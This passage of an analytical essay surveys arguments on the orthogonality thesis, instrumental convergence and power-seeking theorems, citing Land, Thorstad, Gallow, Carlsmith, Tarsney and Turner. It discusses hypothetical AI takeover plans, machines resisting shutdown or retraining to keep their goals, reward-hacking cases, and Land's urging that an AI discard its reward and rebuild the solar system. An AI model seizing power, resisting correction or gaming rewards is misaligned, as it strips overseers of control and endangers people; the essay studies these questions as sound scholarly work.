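| | Ann's loss if it rains | Ann's loss if it's dry | Ann's expected loss | Ben's loss if it rains | Ben's loss if it's dry | Ben's expected loss |
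|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No umbrella | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |

Ben's expected losses are exactly two thirds of Ann's for every option, so the two always make the same choice. An observer could not tell from their choices what each of them believes and what each values. Taylor infers that if an agent's beliefs change with intelligence, its values probably do too. The example doesn't establish this, because an engineer could still store beliefs and values in different parts of a program, even if an observer couldn't separate them. Taylor considers this argument weaker than another, which is that unintelligent agents can't work out consistent preferences, so how consistent an agent's preferences are depends on its intelligence.

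Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. Wei Dai replied in a comment on her post that if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which match ours, steering them towards those is as important as ever.

### The cost of keeping an old goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post on Less Wrong from April 2026, uses Taylor's point about ontology to defend Land's stronger conclusion. It grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible in principle but denies that training, self-modification and competition would be likely to end in one. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, had made a similar distinction, writing that a state can exist in the space of possible minds without being stable or at all probable.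 The post's argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's goal is part of its picture of the world.
2. As the agent becomes more intelligent, this picture changes, and the agent must translate its goal into the new terms.
3. Translating the goal takes effort, and so does resisting changes that would make the agent's motives more adaptive.
4. An agent that wants intelligence and wider options for their own sake avoids this burden.
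5. In a long and ruthless competition, agents with the burden tend to lose to agents without it.

How much this matters depends on how much the translation slows growth. A machine that started with one kilogram of hardware would need about 101 doublings to reach the mass of the Sun, about 2 × 10^30 kg. A rival that started at the same size but grew 1% more slowly would have doubled about 100 times by then, so it would be half as large, which might be enough to lose a war. But if the translation slowed growth by only one part in a million, the rival would be about 0.007% smaller. The post doesn't estimate the slowdown, and a machine that understood physics well enough to take apart a planet might find it easy to keep track of paperclips.

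The fourth step is also doubtful, because "intelligence" is no more a basic quantity in physics than a paperclip is, so it needs translating too. A machine that wanted more intelligence would have to decide whether two copies of a mind are more intelligent than one, or whether a fast mind is more intelligent than a deep one. If it chose a bad measure, it might use its resources to improve its score on a test. Competition would eliminate machines whose measures were too poor, but it would also eliminate paperclip maximisers with clumsy definitions and leave those with workable ones.

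### Valuing intelligence only as a means

A paperclip maximiser could pursue intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, even though nobody wants paperclips for their own sake. In the same way, a machine that expected intelligence to yield paperclips could work out how to become more intelligent.

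Taylor extends this point in her review. A paperclip maximiser and an AI devoted to human values would both want to turn most of the Earth into computing hardware, collect the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They might not disagree until millions of years later, when they decide what to build. An intelligence maximiser would do the same things. If all three behave alike while they compete, competition can't favour one final goal over another.

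The 2026 post answers that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and in situations nobody foresaw. This is partly plausible, because the benefits of curiosity are hard to predict, and a machine that investigated only what seemed likely to produce paperclips might miss discoveries that a more curious rival would make. But a clever maximiser could see this too and set aside resources for open-ended research. Valuing thought for its own sake also has a disadvantage. A chess player who enjoys analysis too much runs out of time, and a machine that valued every new theorem might lose to one that stopped thinking when it had thought enough. The selection argument works only if the advantage of valuing intelligence for itself outweighs this disadvantage, and nobody has shown that it does.

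### A winner with no competitors left

Even if competition favoured minds that want intelligence, it might end too soon to matter. The first machine to become far more capable than the rest could disable its rivals while its goal was still to make paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility "the real crux". It replies that a machine without rivals would still have hard mental work to do, since it would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee.

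That shows why the winner would go on needing intelligence, but not why it would come to want intelligence for its own sake. Without rivals, it could keep doing the extra work of translating its goal indefinitely. Land's view is most plausible if competition would begin again inside the winner. Copies of the machine in distant star systems might develop different goals, and those that cared less about paperclips might spread faster. Whether a superintelligence could prevent this is an open question.

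The post also argues that it is contradictory for a machine to be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the machine could notice this and keep pursuing the goal, just as parents who learn that their love for their children came from evolution usually keep loving them.

Taylor finds a related difficulty in Land's political theory. Land thinks good governments learn by internal experiment what they would otherwise learn by losing to competitors. She argues that if a government became good enough at this, nobody could do better by leaving it or competing with it. Land's own theory would then describe how the Darwinian struggle he considers limitless could end.

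### What evolution left in people

Evolution is the longest competition we can observe, and it has left people with many final goals. They love their friends, enjoy music and mourn the dead. Land can reply that each of these began as a means to something else, but that would support Bostrom, because it would show that selection can turn all sorts of means into ends. Affection for children, for example, is not one of Omohundro's drives and grew out of the particular needs of animals whose young are helpless.

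The 2026 post argues that intelligence differs from a trait like claws because it is useful in every environment, not just one. It also cites human history as a sign of where selection leads. The urge to explore the next valley led people to map the afterglow of the Big Bang, and the desire for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. These examples suggest that goals become broader as minds become more capable, but they don't show that goals converge on intelligence, because people also use rockets for war and mathematics for gambling.

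Evolution doesn't always reward intelligence either. A reader of the post pointed out that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Simple programs that replicated quickly and copied useful tricks from each other might likewise beat a few very intelligent ones. Another commenter replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is a good answer about ants, but programs might adapt much faster. Land himself describes selection against intelligence in his essay "IQ Shredders", where he argues that cities attract talented people, use up their time and leave them with few children.

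The fact that evolution produced us is only weak evidence that it tends toward intelligence. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom warns against assuming that because simple replicators evolved into higher organisms, this was almost inevitable. Any creatures able to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve must already have evolved it, even if selection hardly ever leads to it.

The post names some results that would count against it. One is that increasingly capable AI models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their picture of the world. Another is that agents with narrow, rigid targets regularly beat, in complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence. Researchers could start to test the second with simulated agents, but a simulation would cover only a tiny part of the competition Land has in mind.

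### No safety for people

Unlike Müller and Cannon or the moral realists, Land offers no hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine might decide to spare us. In "Pythia Unbound" he discusses an imaginary AI that answers questions and wants people to press its reward button. It wins their trust with good answers. When someone asks it to cure a rare disease, it supplies the design for a virus that is really a tiny machine, and the virus converts the Earth into equipment for pressing the button. Land objects that the AI still cares about the button. He urges it to forget its reward, improve its own intelligence and rebuild the solar system as computing machinery.

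The two outcomes are the same for people on Earth. If Land is right, giving a superintelligence kinder goals would also be pointless, since it would outgrow them just as it would outgrow the goal of making paperclips. His argument therefore attacks the orthogonality thesis but implies that the danger from AI is harder to avoid. Land also treats the drives of intelligence as inevitable, while other critics doubt their strength.

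Land and Bostrom disagree about whether our replacement by such machines would be a loss. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, whether it counts as a catastrophe depends partly on whether the machines are conscious, and nothing in Land's argument implies that they would be. The 2026 post expresses the hope that they might produce understanding and beauty of their own, but gives no assurance that people would be there to see it. It predicts that most of the danger in the near future will come from powerful machines that are too crude to reflect on their goals.

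## Whether useful means become dangerous drives

Critics who doubt that the drives are strong mostly grant the orthogonality thesis, at least for the sake of argument. Power may be useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that almost any capable machine will seize it. A machine might have a use for more power but not seek it, because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits or because doing so would conflict with its other goals.

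### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that certain goals are useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls these two claims apart and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe needs:

1. Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
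2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal realisation concerns one goal at a time, but an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for that one. It also matters how far an agent pursues a useful means. Most people want to be paid each month, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unattractive, not only because they expect to fail.

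Even an agent without scruples has to weigh what it would gain from power against what it would give up to get it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. When people say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain power, they may mean that power would be useful to it or that trying to get power would be worth the effort and risk, and only the second claim predicts what the machine will do.

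Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument Thorstad criticises, answers objections of this kind by arguing that seeking power makes more sense when it is easy to get. It makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People seek less power than they could use partly because their abilities are close to those of their peers and because laws, other people and their own ethics hold them back. A machine that could get power easily might be like the person crossing the street.

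The cheque example answers Gallow better than it answers Thorstad. It makes getting rich easy, but picking up a cheque hurts nobody, so the example doesn't show what people with ordinary scruples would do if the easy money belonged to someone else. Carlsmith has acknowledged that the discussion of instrumental convergence is among the weakest parts of his 2021 report. He still thinks that planning ability tends to lead to power-seeking in some circumstances, but accepts that one must also ask whether a real machine would be in those circumstances.

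### How misaligned a dangerous machine would have to be

Defenders of the claim that machines will pursue goals catastrophically often argue that companies will release misaligned machines, meaning machines with goals that people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to see far too little wrong with disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that what it could realistically achieve would, in its view, outweigh the harm.

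The known failures are much milder. One program, which lost points for every dry tomato it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which earned points for the height of a red brick's underside, flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. Both programs did what their designers rewarded, which was not quite what the designers wanted. In other cases the reward was right, but the program learned a goal that worked only in training. An agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

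The computer scientist Stuart Russell extends this pattern to a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to test treatments. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a language model that was already far from the best. When told to imagine itself as a superintelligence with this one aim, it proposed sensible research and refused his suggestion to infect people. He argues that a system with this much understanding of morality would not need a crude formula for a goal, and that training in a wide range of situations makes strange goals, such as hoarding keys, less likely.

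Thorstad is right that none of the recorded examples comes close to what the catastrophic claim requires. But his test of GPT-4o adds little because, as he notes, a machine that wanted to disempower people would hardly tell them so. We should expect a reassuring answer from both a safe machine and a dangerous one, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change our estimate of which one we have. Tests of what models do when they are able to act are more informative. Thorstad also concludes only that the arguments he examines fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit, not that such pursuit is unlikely.

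### Desires drawn at random

If we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, we might treat them as a random draw and work out what most draws would lead it to do. Gallow does this for an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants that she has desires and that nobody designed them. Each possible outcome has a number for how well it satisfies her desires, and she chooses the act with the highest expected value. The numbers are random, subject to three conditions. Every outcome's number has the same average across draws, each number is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and knowing some of the numbers doesn't help predict the rest.

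In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Each set of desires that favours seizing a power station is matched by an equally probable set that favours leaving it alone by the same margin. This holds even if the power station would be useful, because Sia may also care about how she gets what she wants. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she might not want to stop in order to turn humanity into computers.

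With three or more acts, the probabilities need not be equal. Gallow finds that if the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected value that averages many random numbers, so it tends to be middling. An act with one certain result is more likely to be excellent or terrible. If one act has a certain result and two others each have two equally likely results, Sia will choose the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. The chance of choosing the certain act never passes 50%, however uncertain the others become, because it beats any single rival only half the time.

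This bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Sia can't know what she would choose after making herself more intelligent, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. The outcome of an attempt to exterminate humanity would depend on how people fought back.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between building a bridge and a tower, or accept new desires that will certainly make her build a bridge. She may care about what she builds, about whether her desires change, or about both. The table shows three possible draws.

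| Result | Value in draw 1 | Value in draw 2 | Value in draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires kept, bridge built | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Desires kept, tower built | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Desires changed, bridge built | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Sia's choice | Keep | Keep | Change |

If all three numbers come from the same bell curve, each result is equally likely to be her favourite. She then keeps her desires with probability 2/3, only because two of the three results require it.

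The same reasoning produces a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose there are five prizes, and each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Only one of the five requires her to stop on the first day, so she waits with probability 4/5. With a hundred prizes, that probability is 99%. This bias is strong, but Gallow denies that it favours survival or power. In his example, Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice after each game she survives, up to a limit of ten games. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the eleven possible plans, she has a 10/11 chance of starting with a game of roulette, even though someone who plays all ten games has only a 16% chance of surviving.

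Gallow concludes that these biases give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. A future without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents constantly force decisions on us. He finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and accepts that Sia might resist if engineers tried to shut her down to change her. But people might help her as well as threaten her. An act can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely, just as people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but probably won't say either.

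His results are less comforting than they sound, because they also set a minimum probability for every act, which is 25% when Sia has three options and 12.5% when she has four. If one of four options would destroy humanity, a one in eight chance that she takes it is alarming. With thousands of options the minimum is negligible, and the risk depends on how many of the options are catastrophic, which the model does not specify.

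Gallow's argument also depends heavily on the condition that the values Sia assigns to different outcomes are unrelated. From the fact that she loves a world with a million paperclips, we can infer nothing about how she would feel about a world with a million and one. Neither paperclip maximisers nor people are like this. If similar outcomes have similar values, the same resources can serve many variants of a goal, which strengthens the case for seeking them. But desires that a machine learns from human writing would also have a structure, which might include something like Thorstad's objections to robbery. Gallow thinks the question needs research on the desires of actual systems.

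### An agent that drops its goal

The bias towards keeping one's desires matters because a machine that protects its goals will resist correction. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require such protection. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to the ends one has) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it no longer has that goal.

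A student who wants to become a doctor fails by her own standards if she skips the entrance exam, but not if she has stopped wanting to be a doctor. Someone might say that she gave up too easily, but they would be criticising her choice of ends.

The argument applies better to a sudden change of heart than to a planned one. If engineers offer to retrain a paperclip maximiser to make staples, it will judge the offer by the goal it still has, as in Häggström's example of ecosystem preservation. Accepting would be a poor way to get more paperclips made, just as signing up today for a treatment that removes the wish to practise medicine would be a poor way for the student to become a doctor. Sia faces the same kind of choice in Gallow's example, because she evaluates the change with the desires she has before it.

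Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right about every case, they have shown only that rationality permits a machine to drop its goal, not that the machine will. A machine free to change its goals might accept correction from its engineers, but it might also drift away from a good goal they had given it.

### Useful compared with what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines what makes something a means. Bostrom needs the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. On an obvious definition, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but philosophers have found it hard to say more likely than what. If the comparison is with doing nothing, doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet an applicant who is certain to get a job unless he pesters the university promotes his goal by doing nothing.

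Sharadin's solution is to state the comparison each time: an act promotes a goal relative to a particular alternative act. In his example, a man called Brett has a reason, whatever his goals, to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. The claim sounds terrifying when the alternative is left out, but people need to avoid Brett only if he is likely to face that choice.

Bostrom's claim also depends on what the alternative is. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if a machine has no third option. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income, for machines as well as people, would be enough to prevent that situation. The worrying claim is that extreme amounts would help more than moderate ones, and this is false for many goals. For example, if Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop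 right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar.

On another account of promotion, an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Sharadin argues that this account does not help Bostrom. If a machine's goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, each grain it counts brings the world closer to that goal, but owning a power station does not. The account seems too strict to be a full theory of means, since buying a train ticket would not promote the goal of reaching another city. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with probability, which brings back the question of alternatives.

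Defenders of Bostrom can point to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources always seem better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most machines would have such goals. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would be happy to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire extreme resources can also go wrong in ways that a modest attempt cannot.

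Bostrom's example of a machine that wants 32 paperclips suggests why a maximiser might seek more resources even when its goal is limited. It might want a million dollars in case the shop has raised its prices, or another factory in case it has miscounted its paperclips. But the gain in probability is minute, so the argument works only if acquiring more involves almost no drawback or delay. And since a machine chooses among everything it could do, it will seize power only if its best plan for seizing power is better than its best alternative.

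### When power-seeking can be predicted

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is true in the idea of convergence. He measures an agent's power by what it can bring about, including how probable it can make different outcomes. Like Gallow, he considers agents that have random goals and maximise expected utility, but he allows that the value of one outcome may be evidence about the value of others.

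Suppose an agent can move to one of two positions, and one lets it do everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. With some idealisation, survival and free information fit this description, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and one that learns something can still ignore it.

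Gallow anticipated results of this kind and found them uninteresting. He argued that if power means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that his results also show that an agent will give something up to gain power, though not how much. He agrees that real choices seldom fit his conditions, because most acts open some possibilities and close others.

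He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, which are easiest to illustrate with four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/6. The table gives the best expected value that two different agents can get in each position.

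| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, which gives it the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses B, which gives it the power to aim at the one good outcome. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't say which position gives it more of what it wants.

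The difficulty disappears as power becomes absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have everything A and B offer, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence could predict the behaviour of a machine with a good chance of near-absolute power. It would predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

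A machine might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney thinks that someone who knows nothing about the machine's goals should consider this no more likely than an attraction to power, so on balance the machine might still lean towards power. But gaining power need not mean taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would each give way to anyone who asked for different toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way, as Bostrom expects of people and a paperclip maximiser.

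### How easy a takeover would have to be

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. A rational machine would compare its best plan for taking over the world with its best alternative that doesn't involve takeover. He names five things that affect the comparison: how satisfied the machine would be with the alternative, how much it would value the world it could take over, how much it would dislike what it had to do to take over, how likely it would be to succeed, and how much it would dislike the results of failure.

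Carlsmith says the classic argument depends heavily on a single system so powerful that it could take over very easily, by many routes. He imagines someone who wants to spend the week with his family and to make one paperclip. This person could take over the world to become a little more certain that the paperclip exists, but he would have to leave his family for a month of hacking and construction. He has a good reason to stay at home, even if he has no moral objection to the plan.

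Whether a machine tries to take over can depend heavily on its chance of success, as a simple example shows. Suppose the machine gives each outcome a value between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If it leaves people in charge, it gets one outcome. If it takes over, it can pick the best of nine others. If it tries and fails, it gets 0. The best of nine has an average value of 90, so the probability that the machine tries is 0.9 multiplied by its chance of success. The last column of the table gives the results for a machine that values leaving people in charge at 90.

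| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Probability of an attempt if the alternative has a random value | Probability of an attempt if the alternative is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 86% | 39% |
| 90% | 81% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |

The machine in this example has no scruples, but it will often leave people alone if it expects to fail or is content with what it has. Carlsmith suggests that people could try to make machines more satisfied with the alternative to takeover, and that there may also be moral reasons to do so. But contentment is a weaker safeguard when takeover is easy. When success is certain, a contented machine still attempts takeover in 61% of cases.

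Having many routes to power would also make a machine's ethical constraints less effective. Suppose engineers give it a firm rule against killing. The rule protects us if the only plan that would work involves killing, but if a thousand plans would work, the machine may find one that doesn't count as killing by its own understanding of the word. Carlsmith presents this as part of the classic argument, but he names weak points elsewhere in it. The argument often assumes that machines will care about the very distant future, although companies may only want them to plan a year ahead. It also barely covers cases in which several machines would have to cooperate to take over.

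On LessWrong, a commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* objected that the argument proves too much. He pointed out that almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, and that the rest of the world could overpower him but has not violently done so. He concluded that a takeover can be possible and easy without being rational. His example is a good reason not to treat every difference in values as a motive for conquest. But the rest of the world would gain very little by overpowering one man, and scruples and laws restrain most of the people who could do it. A machine that could take control of the Earth's resources would gain much more, and the two sides dispute whether it would have comparable restraints.

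A catastrophe could happen even if Thorstad's claim about a wide range of agents and Gallow's about most desires are both false. One sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goals might be enough. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Much smaller chances can add up if there are many such agents. If thirty agents each had a 2% chance of attempting a takeover, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If they all came from similar training and shared the same goals, the chance of any attempt would be closer to 2%, but an attempt might involve all thirty.

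A machine that tried to seize power might still fail. Thorstad is right that very few people seek to rule the world, but some have, and other people with similar abilities stopped them. A lone machine would face the same obstacle if there were many others of similar ability and most were willing to help people resist it, but not if it were far ahead of all the others.

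## What the theorems on utility and power-seeking prove

Thorstad and Gallow deny that anyone has shown that most capable machines would seek dangerous amounts of power. Defenders of the drives have tried to prove it mathematically. They argue that capable machines will tend towards maximising expected utility to avoid trades that leave them worse off, that most reward functions give a machine reason to stay switched on, and that most goals a machine could learn are bad for people. The mathematics is mostly sound, but it shows less about real machines than many readers have assumed.

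### Money pumps

Suppose a trading program prefers gold to silver, silver to copper, and copper to gold, and will pay £1 to swap its bar for one it prefers. It starts with a gold bar, and a dealer offers it one swap after another.

| Swap | What the program then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gold for copper | Copper | £1 |
| Copper for silver | Silver | £2 |
| Silver for gold | Gold | £3 |

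The program has its gold bar back and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. A utility function gives each metal one number, and numbers can't rank things in a circle, so a program that maximised a utility function over metals and money would not lose money this way.

Omohundro's traveller, who drives round three cities, has the same problem. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both expect optimisation to remove such weaknesses until an agent looks like an expected-utility maximiser. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney assumes this kind of agent in his proofs but is sceptical of the argument for it.

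One reason for doubt is that the metal dealer threatens only agents with circular preferences, which are just one way to depart from expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent ranks gambles by expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. They must not run in circles, must cover every pair of options, must not change when the agent mixes both options with the same third gamble, and must not jump when a probability changes slightly.

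The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a more basic objection in 2018, that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if the complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. Yet this robot would gain no utility from acquiring a power station. The trading program's behaviour also maximises utility if swapping metals gives it more utility than the £3 it loses.

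A defender can answer that companies won't build twitching robots. They want machines that cure diseases or win contracts, and a machine with such a goal can lose something it values in a bad trade. This is reasonable, but the prediction then depends on what companies want, and the money pump adds little to it. Having a utility function also doesn't imply wanting power, because an agent whose utility is highest when it obeys its owners is an expected-utility maximiser too.

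### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who defended credences against Masrani on the Effective Altruism Forum, has argued against the condition that preferences must cover every pair of options. Suppose a machine can work in Norway or in Chile and prefers neither, even if the Norwegian job pays an extra £100. The machine isn't indifferent between the original jobs, because then the extra £100 would make it prefer Norway. No utility function fits these attitudes. If it assigned the two jobs the same number, the machine would prefer Norway with the extra £100, and if it assigned them different numbers, the machine would prefer one of the original jobs.

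Thornley proposes that such a machine can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose it starts with the Norwegian job plus £100 and is willing to swap that for the job in Chile. Without the policy, it could then swap Chile for the Norwegian job without the £100, and end up £100 worse off. With the policy, it refuses the second swap because it has already given up the Norwegian job plus £100. It still has no general preference between the two countries.

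The gaps can still lead to missed gains. Anna, with her range of credences about the power grid, was safe from a guaranteed loss but could miss a certain profit. A machine that often missed gains like this would have some reason to fill the gaps, though nobody has shown that the reason would be strong enough to make it fill them all. Thornley has proposed leaving some of them open on purpose. A machine with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would give up nothing to delay the shutdown.

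Adam Bales, another philosopher, examined the argument that advanced AI will act as if maximising expected utility because it will avoid exploitation. He concluded that the argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails helps us to model advanced AI. Thorstad cites Bales for doubts about whether artificial agents will optimise goals in this sense at all, but sets those doubts aside and objects to the power-seeking theorems on other grounds.

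### Measuring power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues start from an agent that is already perfect at collecting reward and ask what it would do under most reward functions.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there. The agent multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s.

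Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so they average over possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent receives it whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per future step. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

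The main example is a small world with eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut itself down, and it can never go back. Each room has an entrance and two other states. The table shows the power of three states if every state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

| Position | What the agent can do from there | Power at γ = 0.9 |
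|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Lower spot, left room | Stay, or visit the upper spot and come straight back | 0.59 |
| Lower spot, right room | Stay in either spot, or move between them | 0.67 |

One random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. In the right room the agent can stay in the better spot permanently, but in the left room it can visit the upper spot only every other step.

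### A vote among relabelled rewards

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewarded nothing but shutdown, shutdown would have the most power. To avoid choosing a particular set, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make each action optimal.

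In an example of Thorstad's, an agent values shutdown at 3, both spots in the left room at 2, both spots in the right room at 1, and the start and the two entrances at 0, so it would shut itself down. But there are 1,680 different ways to arrange those eight numbers. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the number of arrangements that favor each outcome is as follows.

| Best choice | Number of arrangements | Share |
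|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 321 | 19% |
| Enter one of the rooms | 1,210 | 72% |
| Shutting down ties with a room | 149 | 9% |

The proof starts with any arrangement that makes shutdown better than the right room and swaps shutdown's number with that of one spot in the room, which makes the room better. Different arrangements always give different results after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour the right room as favour shutdown, and the room's second spot adds more that favour the room. In Pac-Man, a move towards a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

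An agent with random goals isn't always more likely to choose the larger set of options. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can either take a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of three outcomes, or choose between two other lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The agent takes the single lottery whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, and one of the pair whenever it prefers the second, so if its goals are random, each choice is equally likely. This is true even though the pair includes a copy of the single lottery with the first two outcomes exchanged, plus another lottery.

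An optimal agent does not always move towards power, either. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post correcting an early account of the theorem, Alexander Turner imagines someone choosing between college, which leads to two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third. She could still go to college after trade school, so trade school keeps all three careers open and gives her more power. But if each career is equally likely to be her favourite, she will go straight to college two times in three. Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out the problem, and Turner conceded that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought".

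In the published paper, Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They assume that the agent can see the whole state of its world and always acts optimally, and they accept that most real tasks and trained systems do not meet these conditions.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad first objects that the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents who care about the distant future would also gather resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet understand formally when their kind of power-seeking harms other agents. Even an agent that wants to save the whales would like to be in a better position to do so.

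Thorstad is right about what the theorem covers. Avoiding shutdown still matters, because many people first respond to the danger by saying that somebody could switch the machine off. Thorstad accepts that the result would help to answer them, but it does so only if the machine is already dangerous for some other reason.

Another theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to describing conquest. Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that they divide the universe into regions and imagine a superintelligent agent that adds up the value of all the regions and moves resources between them. The agent will not mind draining a region to which it is indifferent. Draining it would be a catastrophe for anyone living there, but the theorem assumes the indifference, and the two sides dispute whether advanced machines would be indifferent to people.

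### Dreamland

In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave the network. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem then implies that most relabelled reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

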